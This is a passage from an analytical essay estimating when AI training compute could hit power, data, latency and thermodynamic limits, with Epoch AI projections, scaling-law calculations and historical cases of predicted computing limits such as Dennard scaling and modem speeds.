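| Moving data starts to leave H100s idle | Technology | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2.3 (2027) | 4.0 (2029) |
| 300 trillion tokens of text, at 20 per parameter | Supply | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 (2028) | 4.4 (2029) |
| 10 gigawatts, Rubin chips in 8-bit | Supply | 7 × 10²⁹ | 4.5 (2030) | 7.9 (2033) |
| Latency wall | Technology | 2 × 10³¹ | 6.6 (2032) | 11.6 (2037) |
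| 10 gigawatts, chips at the CMOS limit in 4-bit | Technology and supply | 4 × 10³² | 8.4 (2033) | 14.8 (2040) |
| Latency wall if light crossing 100 metres were the only delay | Law | 1.2 × 10³⁴ | 10.6 (2036) | 18.5 (2044) |
| 10 gigawatts, Landauer-based figure for 8-bit | Law and supply | 3 × 10³⁶ | 14.0 (2039) | 24.6 (2050) |

Even with fivefold growth, no limit set by physical law comes before 2036. The two earliest limits, on using more chips efficiently and on the supply of text, are also the least rigid. Past 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, extra chips still speed up a training run, but less efficiently. The larger racks sold since 2024 probably raise that threshold to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which the trend would reach in early 2029. Developers who run short of text can repeat it, add images and video, or generate problems with checkable answers.

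The date for the CMOS limit is misleading, because chips cannot improve that fast. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, or one joule for every 4.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A training run drawing ten gigawatts for 100 days would use 77 times as much energy, so using all of the 800,000-fold headroom would also require chips to be about 10,000 times as efficient. At one doubling every 2.7 years, they would be only about nine times as efficient by 2033. Shorter number formats and higher utilisation would help, but the total gain would still be far below 10,000.

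A run held to 10 gigawatts would therefore stop growing much sooner. If Rubin's successors improve at that pace, training compute growing fivefold a year would reach the 10-gigawatt limit in late 2030. With 40% utilisation and another 30% of power for cooling and other equipment, it would reach the limit in late 2029. Ten times more power would add only about 1.7 years.

The starting point is uncertain too. On the trend, the largest run in November 2026 would use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but if no run has yet exceeded Grok 4's, every date in the table becomes 16 months later. Enough hardware exists for an on-trend run. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest known site, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, which could perform 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

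Reaching 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2027 also looks possible, though it would take nearly all of one site's computing capacity. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. At about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, those runs would total 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. This is slower than fivefold yearly growth, so continuing that trend after 2027 would require longer runs, shorter number formats or several sites at once.

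### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

The most detailed attempt to compare these constraints is Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. For each constraint, Epoch AI gave every input a range of plausible values, drew from those ranges at random, and calculated the largest training run the constraint would allow.

| Constraint | Available for one run in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
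|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Two to nine months of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Together, the constraints allowed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's estimated compute. Epoch AI expected power to bind first and chips second.

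The power estimate shows how the method works. US data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts. At 15% growth a year, that would reach 90 gigawatts in 2030. Websites, cloud services and other ordinary uses would need 60 of those. Epoch AI assumed that the best-supplied company would get a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and put 80% of its share into one training run, which would therefore have 8 gigawatts.

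A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B's. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Power demand would then grow only about 200-fold, from 27 megawatts to 6 gigawatts, which is just within the supply.

The latency estimate is a range that includes the 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in the first table, but it is calculated differently. It counts eight matrix multiplications per layer, where Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model has four, and it assumes that delays grow with the number of servers exchanging results. In Epoch AI's example for a very large cluster, each multiplication takes 50 microseconds instead of 9. Batches of 60 million tokens and a nine-month run offset much of the added delay, and the example gives 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

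### How the 2024 assumptions have held up

Two years later, the chip forecast looks about right or slightly cautious. Epoch AI assumed that each year chip production would grow by 30 to 100% and each chip would get 44% faster, so new computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts actual growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year.

The total stock of AI chips is growing faster than the forecast requires. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and the stock tripled that year. The 2024 study's median is 100 million chips for one training run. If that run uses 26% of the world's stock, as the study assumes, the total would be about 385 million. The stock would have to grow only 1.8-fold a year to reach that by the end of 2030.

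That 26% share looks too high for now. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, which had to cover research and serving customers as well as training. Google owned about a quarter, but its AI laboratory probably used less than half of that. Customer demand may also leave less compute for training. Another analysis listed by Epoch AI found that demand for generated tokens was apparently growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

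Power has turned out easier to get than the study assumed. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. Outside forecasts gave OpenAI and Anthropic 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. If those forecasts are roughly right, the two companies will by then have more than a third of the 30 gigawatts the study expected for all AI in the United States in 2030, although some of their capacity may be abroad. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the largest site has just passed the bottom of the range of 1 to 5 gigawatts.

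Money may now be the tighter constraint. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If the two leading companies together held 20% of the world's AI compute and both grew at OpenAI's rate, their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. From then on they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. For them to keep growing fourfold a year, the industry's spending would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Financing does not seem to be the immediate obstacle, according to a case study of Anthropic that Epoch AI published in August 2026.

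Longer training runs cannot make up the shortfall for long either. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and warns that growth could slow after 2027, when runs should reach their practical maximum length. A mixed path, in which compute grows fivefold a year until mid-2030 and 2.5-fold a year afterwards, is therefore more plausible than either column of the first table, and would reach the latency wall in 2033.

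### What a ceiling would do to the loss

The scaling law of 2022 translates a ceiling on compute into a floor under the model's error. The reducible loss is the part above E, the loss that no model can remove. When developers choose the best balance of parameters and tokens for each budget, both reducible terms shrink at the same rate:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent is −0.154, so ten times more compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted exponents give −0.18, which corresponds to a 34% reduction. The next table shows how much of the reducible loss of a Grok 4-sized run would remain at each limit.

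| Limit | FLOP | Left with the 2022 exponents | Left with the refitted exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving data starts to leave H100s idle | 2 × 10²⁸ | 57% | 51% |
| 10 gigawatts, Rubin chips | 7 × 10²⁹ | 33% | 27% |
| Latency wall | 2 × 10³¹ | 20% | 15% |
| 10 gigawatts at the CMOS limit | 4 × 10³² | 12% | 9% |
| 10 gigawatts, Landauer-based figure | 3 × 10³⁶ | 3% | 2% |

A model at the latency wall would therefore still have about a fifth of today's reducible loss. This is a long extrapolation from the formula, since the wall is at over ten million times the compute used for Chinchilla. It also assumes enough fresh data, but a compute-optimal run of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP would need about 8,000 trillion tokens, about 27 times the usable stock of text.

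Removing four fifths of the reducible loss would lower the total loss only slightly, because very little of it is reducible. With the 2022 constants, the best model for Grok 4's budget would have a loss of 1.775, and the best model at the latency wall would have a loss of 1.707. The average probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a geometric average) would rise from 17% to 18%.

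### Why loss is a poor guide to ability

A change this small could still matter a lot. The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens in ordinary text are weak evidence of whether a model can do anything difficult. A few steps may determine whether a mathematical proof is correct, but they hardly affect the average.

Small improvements also add up over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with no chance to correct itself, completes a task of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. The loss formula cannot predict which of these accuracies a model will reach with a given amount of compute.

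The comparison also fails in the other direction, because a larger run can produce a less useful model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was a very large model that many people found disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. That is an outsider's belief, not a measurement, but OpenAI did change course with GPT-5. Each earlier GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and continuing that pattern would have required 10²⁷ FLOP for the first phase of GPT-5's training.

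Test scores have meanwhile risen faster. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index. The best score on that index has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this training gained 6 points a year. Some of the difference comes from the extra computation that reasoning models do for each answer, which training compute does not include.

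### More ability from the same computation

A limit on FLOP restricts the number of operations in training, but capability also depends on how well developers use them. Researchers usually measure progress in training methods by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result, and their estimates vary widely.

Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Their 95% range is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. At those rates, over the 6.6 years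 it would take to reach the latency wall, the compute needed would fall almost a thousandfold by the central estimate, and between 50-fold and 60,000-fold across the range.

It is unclear whether such gains would continue if compute stopped growing. Earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested individual improvements in small models and could account for less than a hundredfold of it. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with compute. If that pattern is general, part of the apparent progress in methods depends on ever larger training runs, and a ceiling on compute would slow that progress too.

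Running a finished model has also become cheaper, though the size of the gain again depends on the measure. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Changes in prices and chips account for some of that fall. In a narrower comparison, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work.

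### Forethought's combined estimate

Forethought tried to add up all the room for improvement before AI meets what it calls effective physical limits. Its measure is effective compute, which counts a tenfold gain in efficiency the same as ten times more operations. The 2025 estimate has three parts:

- Better software could add about 12 orders of magnitude.
- Better chips could add about 2 within present silicon technology and 6 in total, close to the Landauer-based figure.
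- More chips could add about 5 with energy collected on Earth, or 14 with all the energy the sun gives off.

The total is 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with the sun's whole output. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and sets aside regulation, cost and diminishing returns.

The production figure is the product of two increases that Forethought supposes are possible: a hundredfold rise in AI chips' share of the world's electricity, now 0.1 to 0.3%, and a 3,000-fold rise in energy capture from solar power. If the second increase is relative to today's total energy use, it comes to about half of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which panels that convert 22% of sunlight could not supply even if they covered the planet. If it is relative to today's electricity use, the panels would need to cover under half of the surface.

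The software figure matters most and has the weakest basis. Forethought assumes that a human lifetime of learning uses 10²⁴ FLOP and that training a future GPT-6 would use 10²⁹. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the brain would be 100,000 times more efficient, which gives 5 orders of magnitude. Forethought then adds 4 to 10 more, because a brain could learn from better data and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible algorithm. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with 12 in the middle.

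Because this method measures the gap as a ratio of two training budgets, a developer who trains a model with ten times more compute appears to create another order of magnitude of room. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the gap to the brain shrinks to 2.7 orders and the midpoint falls from 12 to just under 10. The result would be meaningful if the model and the person had learned the same things, but a language model knows far more facts than anyone and still fails at some tasks people find easy. If its training were equivalent to a hundred human lifetimes of learning, the gap would shrink from five orders to three.

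The figure for the brain's computation is a guess. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gives a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. The lifetime figure roughly corresponds to the middle of that range and leaves out evolution, which gave newborn brains much of their structure. Counting some of evolution as training would narrow the gap.

People learn language from a tiny fraction of the text that models need, which suggests that current training is far from the best possible. We cannot tell from this comparison whether the remaining gain is a factor of a thousand or a trillion.

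### Bits learned per joule

Another way to measure how far training is from a physical limit is to compare what a model learns with the energy used to train it. Takahashi and Hayashi propose measuring this in bits per joule. For a computer that reuses its memory at room temperature, Landauer's principle allows at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

The worked example uses two models from the public Pythia series, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, both trained on about 300 billion tokens. On a standard test text, the smaller model uses 3.44 bits to encode each token and the larger one 2.98. Over a billion tokens, the larger model saves 4.5 × 10⁸ bits. Its training took an estimated 4.4 × 10⁹ joules more, so it saved about 0.1 bits per extra joule, more than 21 orders of magnitude below the Landauer figure.

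The figure of 0.1 bits per joule depends heavily on choices that physics does not determine. With a test text of a trillion tokens instead of a billion, the same two models would score 100 bits per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge this, and they recommend the measure for comparing systems under the same rules.

The number of bits learned per joule can also be estimated from how much a model can memorise, which does not depend on the length of a test text. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, Llama 3.1 405B could hold 1.5 × 10¹² bits. Its training used up to 1.7 × 10¹⁴ joules, so the estimate is about 0.01 bits per joule. Both calculations put current training more than 20 orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit on learning. Little of that gap can be closed in practice, because finding the parameters takes so much arithmetic.

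Each extra joule also improves a model less as training runs grow. If reducible loss falls as C^(−0.154), the improvement from one more joule falls as C^(−1.154) on the same hardware. After a tenfold increase in compute, another joule yields about a fourteenth as much improvement, and at the latency wall it would yield about 200,000 times less than at Grok 4's scale. This decline follows from the shape of the scaling law and would look the same on chips a million times more efficient, so it isn't by itself evidence that training is nearing a physical limit. Takahashi and Hayashi attribute the decline to the way learning algorithms converge and to engineering losses such as idle hardware, memory traffic and cooling.

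## Earlier claims that a limit was near

Engineers and physicists have predicted limits to computing for more than fifty years. Most of the failed predictions described here were roughly right about the physics of one design, but manufacturers then changed the design. Two predictions were correct. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s, and telephone modems reached the maximum speed that information theory allows, though in both cases engineers found other ways to get more speed. These examples can't be used to estimate how often such claims are right, because people mostly retell the ones that failed.

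### The smallest transistor

A transistor is a switch. In the most common kind, the MOS transistor, a voltage on an electrode called the gate lets current flow through a short silicon channel between two contacts. A thin layer of silicon dioxide insulates the gate from the channel. In *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics* (1972), Hoeneisen and Mead calculated how short the channel could get.

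Around each contact lies a depletion region, a zone without mobile charges. If the two regions meet, current can flow even when the gate is off, so the channel has to be at least twice as long as one region is wide. That width is

W = √(2ε(V + φ)/qC),

where V is the supply voltage, φ a built-in voltage of a little under one volt, ε a constant of silicon, q the charge of an electron and C the concentration of added impurity atoms. More impurities make the regions narrower. But the gate then needs a stronger electric field to switch the transistor on, and too strong a field destroys the oxide. Hoeneisen and Mead allowed about half the field at which the oxide comes close to breaking down, a margin they described as arbitrary.

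| Conditions | Shortest channel, in micrometres |
|---|---|
| A 2-volt circuit | 0.4 |
| 0.7 volts and the thinnest usable oxide, 5 nanometres | 0.15 |
| As many impurities as the oxide can tolerate, no applied voltage | 0.02 |

Hoeneisen and Mead's main result was a minimum channel length of 0.4 micrometres, a tenth of the shortest in use at the time. At that length, about 30 million transistors would fit in a square centimetre. The number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and they expected it to reach this limit within a decade.

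Processors reached the predicted maximum density only around 2000, because the doubling slowed long before the limit mattered. An H100 has about 10 billion transistors per square centimetre, over 300 times that maximum. Manufacturers got past the limit by lowering the voltage and thinning the oxide to little more than a nanometre, accepting some leakage through it, and later by changing the insulator and the shape of the transistor. Hoeneisen and Mead had explicitly limited their result to flat silicon transistors with silicon dioxide, "as we know them today".

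Their outermost figure has proved much more accurate. In mass-produced chips with ordinary flat transistors, gates never became shorter than 0.02 micrometres, or 20 nanometres. Even in the newest chips, which use transistors of other shapes, the gates are still roughly 15 nanometres long.

### The density of magnetic disks

By the 1990s, disk engineers worried that as magnetic grains shrank, the energy needed to flip them, KV, would soon be too low to protect the data from heat. In *Thermal stability of recorded information at high densities*, Charap, Lu and He (1997) simulated this for longitudinal recording, in which the magnetic bits lie flat along the track, and estimated a limit of about 40 gigabits per square inch. Semiconductor Digest reports that such predictions ranged from 36 to 100 gigabits per square inch.

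Drives on sale passed 40 gigabits per square inch around 2002, and the densest disks of 2025 hold about fifty times as much. The simulations had assumed the write heads then available, which could not magnetise materials with a much higher K. The first way around the limit was a disk with two coupled magnetic layers. Semiconductor Digest describes measurements in which such disks lost much less signal to heat than single-layer disks of comparable magnetic thickness.

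The larger change was to stand the bits upright. A tall, narrow grain takes up little surface but still has a large volume V, and a soft magnetic layer underneath strengthens the field from the head, which allows a higher K. Sakai, Takenoiri and Uwazumi explain in *Development of Perpendicular Magnetic Recording Media* that this was necessary because longitudinal recording, after years of growth at 60 to 100% a year, was nearing its limit, since the small grains that reduce noise are also less stable.

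The upper predictions were about right for longitudinal recording, which ended at a little over 100 gigabits per square inch, but too low by a factor of at least 20 for disks in general. In *The thermodynamic limits of magnetic recording* (2012), Richter, Lyberatos and colleagues questioned whether the stability of stored data sets the maximum density.

### The leakage forecast

In the early 2000s, many chip designers expected leakage to become the main source of power consumption in processors. Taur (2002), in *CMOS design near the limit of scaling*, warned that both standby and active power would rise steeply below the 100-nanometre generation. He pointed to the thermal energy of electrons, which carries some of them through a transistor that is off, and to tunnelling, which lets electrons pass through a very thin oxide.

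Leakage did grow into a large share of chip power in the mid-2000s. It then stopped growing because manufacturers changed the material and shape of the transistor. In 2007 Intel introduced an insulator based on hafnium. A thick layer of it gives the gate as much control over the channel as a much thinner layer of silicon dioxide, and far fewer electrons tunnel through the thick layer. A few years later, manufacturers introduced transistors whose channel is a raised fin. The gate wraps around three sides of the fin, so it can shut off the current more completely. By 2023, Ho and colleagues considered leakage small enough to leave out of their estimate of the CMOS limit.

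Taur's warning about standby power therefore held for only a few years. His warning about active power held up better, because supply voltages had almost stopped falling.

### The end of Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter. Their rule, now called Dennard scaling, was to divide every length and every voltage by the same factor k. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock rate. The table shows what each quantity is multiplied by.

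| Quantity | Voltage divided by k | Voltage unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance of one transistor | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage squared | 1/k² | 1 |
| Clock rate | k | k |
| Power of one transistor | 1/k² | 1 |
| Transistors per area | k² | k² |
| Power per area | 1 | k² |

For three decades, chipmakers followed this rule to get more transistors and higher clock rates with little increase in heat per area. A new generation typically had k = 1.4. At that value, heat per area doubles with each generation if the voltage stays the same.

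The voltage could not keep falling because of the way a transistor turns off. It conducts fully only above a threshold voltage V_T, but some electrons always have enough thermal energy to get across when the gate is at zero. That leakage is

I_off = I₀ × 10^(−V_T/S),

where I₀ is roughly the current at the threshold. S is at least (k_BT/q) ln 10, or 60 millivolts at room temperature. Lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 volts therefore multiplies the leakage by about 2,000. The supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold for the transistor to switch quickly, so it levelled off at around one volt. Dennard's paper had already noted that this part of a transistor's behaviour does not scale.

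Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, cites a minimum supply voltage of about 200 millivolts. Simple circuits can run at this voltage, but slowly. The 60-millivolt limit comes from thermodynamics but applies only to transistors that work by raising and lowering an energy barrier, so it is a technology limit. Transistors that switch by tunnelling could in principle go below it, but none has replaced ordinary transistors.

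In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling. The chip industry's roadmap had at one point forecast 10 gigahertz for the 45-nanometre generation, but those chips ran at 3 to 4. Clock rates have hardly moved since. AMD lists a peak of 2.4 gigahertz for the MI455X, the AI chip it launched in July 2026.

### What replaced faster clocks

Manufacturers put several processors on one chip instead. Two cores at half the clock rate can do the work of one if the task splits evenly between them, and slower cores can run at a lower voltage. If the voltage falls by 20%, the pair uses 2 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.64 times the power of the single core. Graphics chips took this much further, with thousands of simple arithmetic units, and neural networks happen to consist mostly of arithmetic that can be split among such units. According to *AI and Compute* (Lohn and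 Musser, 2022), the focus on parallel computing that made large AI models possible came mostly from the expectation that progress on single chips would end.

The heat problem also led to a forecast that was too pessimistic. Markov's 2014 review repeated a prediction that designers would soon have to keep 99% of a chip switched off at any moment to stop it from overheating. But an H100 AI chip keeps most of its main arithmetic units busy when it multiplies large matrices. Liquid cooling, short number formats, and designs that use the available power for a few kinds of operation all helped.

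### Telephone modems and Shannon's bound

Modems are the cleanest case of a technology reaching a law limit. A modem turns data into sounds that a telephone line can carry. The telephone network passed frequencies across a range of about 3,100 hertz, and on a good line the signal was about 3,000 times stronger than the noise. Shannon's formula gives a maximum of

3,100 × log₂(1 + 3,000) ≈ 36,000 bits a second.

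A common modem of the early 1960s sent 300 bits a second over a telephone line. Over the next three decades, engineers brought modems closer to Shannon's bound, the maximum rate at which a noisy line can carry data reliably, and in 1996 the fastest standard reached 33,600 bits a second. No modem exceeded the bound on an ordinary analog line.

But by 1998 customers could download at up to 56,000 bits a second. Most of the noise in the calculation came from the telephone exchange, which measured the signal 8,000 times a second and rounded each measurement to one of 256 levels. An internet provider with a digital connection to the network could choose those levels directly, so nothing had to be rounded on the way to the customer. Sending 8,000 levels a second, with about seven usable bits in each, gives 8,000 × 7 = 56,000 bits a second. Uploads were still rounded at the exchange and stayed at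 33,600.

A few years later, DSL replaced the 3,100-hertz range with frequencies up to about a million hertz on the same copper wires, and carried millions of bits a second. Shannon's formula still applied. The earlier frequency range and noise had been properties of the telephone exchange, and the wire could carry much more.

### Loose and tight limits

Markov's review explains much of this pattern by how tight each limit is, meaning how closely real machines can approach it. Technology limits can be tight, but engineers often get around them. Law limits are usually so far away that they are little help in predicting the next few decades. Markov cites two calculations from basic physics that put the remaining life of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor density, at 150 and 600 years. The industry's own roadmap put it at 10 to 20 years.

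His best example of a limit with an avoidable assumption is diffraction. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and optics of the time could focus light of wavelength λ to about λ/2.8, or 69 nanometres for the standard 193-nanometre laser. Manufacturers nevertheless used this laser for the chip generations named 45 down to 14 nanometres. They calculated how the light would blur, then distorted the mask (the stencil for the circuit) so that the blurred image had the right shape. They also printed one layer in several exposures. The diffraction formula was correct, but the limit also assumed that each line had to be printed from a sharp image in a single exposure.

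Markov found one limit from basic physics that is reasonably tight, a result published by David Fisher in 1988. Suppose a calculation takes T steps on one processor, and an engineer spreads it over a grid of processors in d dimensions. Signals travel at a finite speed, so within t steps a result can depend only on processors within a distance proportional to t. There are about t^d of those, and each does at most t steps. Together they do about t^(d+1) steps, which must be at least T, so

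t ≥ T^(1/(d+1)),

apart from a constant factor. For a trillion steps, that is about 10,000 on a flat chip and 1,000 in a solid block, however many processors the engineer adds. The latency wall in AI training has a similar cause.

The chip industry relied on workarounds that nobody had found yet. Its roadmap marked in red every requirement without a known solution, and the red columns became known as the "red brick wall". James Meindl, who spent much of his career calculating the limits of silicon, told SpaceNews that the wall was serious even five years ahead. He said this had generally been true, and that the industry had always needed clever inventions that nobody could predict.

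### The 2022 forecast of training costs

In 2018, OpenAI found that the compute used for the largest AI training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, correctly predicted that this growth would slow. They calculated that, at cloud prices, training a model on that trend would cost $450 million at the end of 2021, more than the Apollo programme's yearly budget (as a share of the economy) by October 2024, and more than US gross domestic product by June 2026.

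Lohn and Musser then tested their assumptions. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Chips would run out even sooner, because by the end of 2025 one model would need every accelerator in every data centre for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might have broken already.

The trend did break. Had it continued, a model released in July 2025 would have needed about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much as Grok 4 used. Even their rough estimate of chip supply was reasonable. It implied about 105 million chips with a combined speed of 1.7 × 10²² operations a second, and the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 have a combined peak speed of about 2 × 10²² operations a second. They had counted too many chips, as they suspected, but chips also became faster.

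Their predictions were less accurate. They expected progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and they reported that some experts doubted whether transformers could run on many more chips in parallel. Growth in compute slowed from 11.5-fold to about fivefold a year, a rate that the cost argument had not ruled out. Grok 4 still used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier.

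### The 2022 forecast for graphics chips

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a 2022 analysis by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, forecast when graphics chips (GPUs) would stop getting faster. They fitted a formula to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021:

log₁₀ P = 10.07 + 0.92 log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 log₁₀(size).

P is the number of 32-bit operations a second, excluding those done by the special matrix units that AI mostly uses. Size is the name of the manufacturing generation in nanometres. The two inputs explained 95% of the variation in log P.

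The forecast continues both trends until each reaches a limit. Transistors stop shrinking somewhere between about 0.7 and 3 nanometres, with 0.7 close to the size of a silicon atom. Designers can then still add cores by using fewer transistors in each, until each core has only the minimum it needs. The median date was 2030 for the first limit and 2033 for the second. In most simulations, progress ended between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second.

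The table compares that range with the speeds of AMD and Nvidia chips, in trillions of operations a second. The 4-bit figures for AMD's MI355X and MI455X also appear in Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*.

| Chip | 32-bit, without matrix units | 4-bit, with matrix units |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X (2023) | 163 | none |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 157 | about 10,000 |
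| AMD MI455X (2026) | 315 | 40,300 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 130 | 35,000 |
| Forecast maximum | 100 to 1,000 | not covered |

All four chips are already within the forecast range, but the forecast has not failed. The MI455X would have to be 3.2 times as fast to reach the top of the range, 10¹⁵. AMD's 32-bit speed doubled in a little over two and a half years between the MI300X and the MI455X, close to the model's doubling time of 2.7 years. At that pace, AMD's chips would reach 10¹⁵ in about 2031.

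The formula still works fairly well too. The MI455X's speed and clock rate imply about 65,600 cores, if each does one multiplication and one addition per cycle. With a size of 2 nanometres, the formula predicts 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a quarter less than AMD's figure.

32-bit speed has become a poor measure of an AI chip. The MI455X does 4-bit operations 128 times as fast as 32-bit ones, and Rubin does them 269 times as fast. Between AMD's last two chips, 4-bit speed quadrupled while 32-bit speed doubled. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu acknowledged leaving out matrix units and stacked chips, but much of the recent progress came from those. A plateau in their measure could come when they predicted and hardly affect AI training.

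The size limit has a different flaw, which is that it applies an atomic limit to the name of a manufacturing generation. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu admit that this name "seems to be a made-up term". The number in the name can keep falling without any transistor shrinking to the size of an atom, as IBM's "sub-1 nanometer" technology shows. They also ran the model on typical GPUs instead of the fastest ones. With the same physical limits, it gave a higher maximum, 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵, and dates from 2032 to 2044. They trusted that version less, but the difference shows how much the answer depends on the fitted trends.

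### The decadal plan

In January 2021 the Semiconductor Research Corporation, a research group funded by chip companies, published its *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors*. Much of the plan compares exponentially growing demand with slowly growing supply. It projected that sensors would produce more data than anyone could transmit or process, stored data would outgrow the supply of silicon for memory chips, and computing would need more energy than the world could provide.

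The sensor forecast, which is the easiest to check, has 45 trillion sensors producing over a million zettabytes a year by 2032. Each sensor would have to produce 22 terabytes a year, slightly more than a high-definition camera recording continuously. Most sensors are simple devices such as thermometers and motion detectors, which produce a tiny fraction of that. Seagate forecasts that all data generated in 2029 will total 527 zettabytes, so reaching a million by 2032 would take a 1,900-fold increase in three years.

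In the plan, computing's energy use doubles about every three years while world energy production grows by about 2% a year. At those rates, computing would use as much energy as the world produces after about 29 years, starting from the electricity data centres used in 2024. Data-centre demand has recently doubled closer to every four and a half years.

A gap between projected demand and supply mainly shows that the projection can't come true. Instead, prices rise, people discard data they don't need, or someone finds a more efficient method. The plan was partly meant to encourage more efficient methods, since it called for an extra $3.4 billion a year in US government research funding. A forecast like this can succeed as a warning if it prompts changes that keep it from coming true.

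### Why the record gives no base rate

These cases are not a random sample, so we can't conclude from them that claims of a limit usually fail. The prediction that disks would stop at 40 gigabits makes a good story because it was wrong, but few people retell the correct prediction that modems would stop below 36,000 bits a second. If half of all such claims were right, but people were five times as likely to retell a wrong one, five out of six retold claims would be wrong.

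Forecasts of continued progress also fail, and people forget many of those too. Besides the 10-gigahertz processor, Markov recalls a 2004 roadmap that forecast quantum computers with 50 qubits (quantum bits) by 2012, but the first ones appeared around 2017. He blames such optimism on forecasters assuming solutions that nobody has developed yet.

Whether a claim counts as correct also depends partly on which reading or part of it one chooses to judge. The disk prediction was nearly right for longitudinal recording but wrong for disks in general. Hoeneisen and Mead were wrong about density by a factor of 300, but their outermost limit on channel length held for flat transistors.

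The chip industry's old roadmaps would provide a fairer sample because they listed expected obstacles in advance, whether or not engineers later overcame them. A researcher could record what had happened to every red entry in every edition by its stated year. That would give a failure rate for predictions of technology limits a few years ahead in one industry, but it would reveal little about law limits, which the roadmaps rarely reached.

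## How to test a claim that AI is close to physical limits

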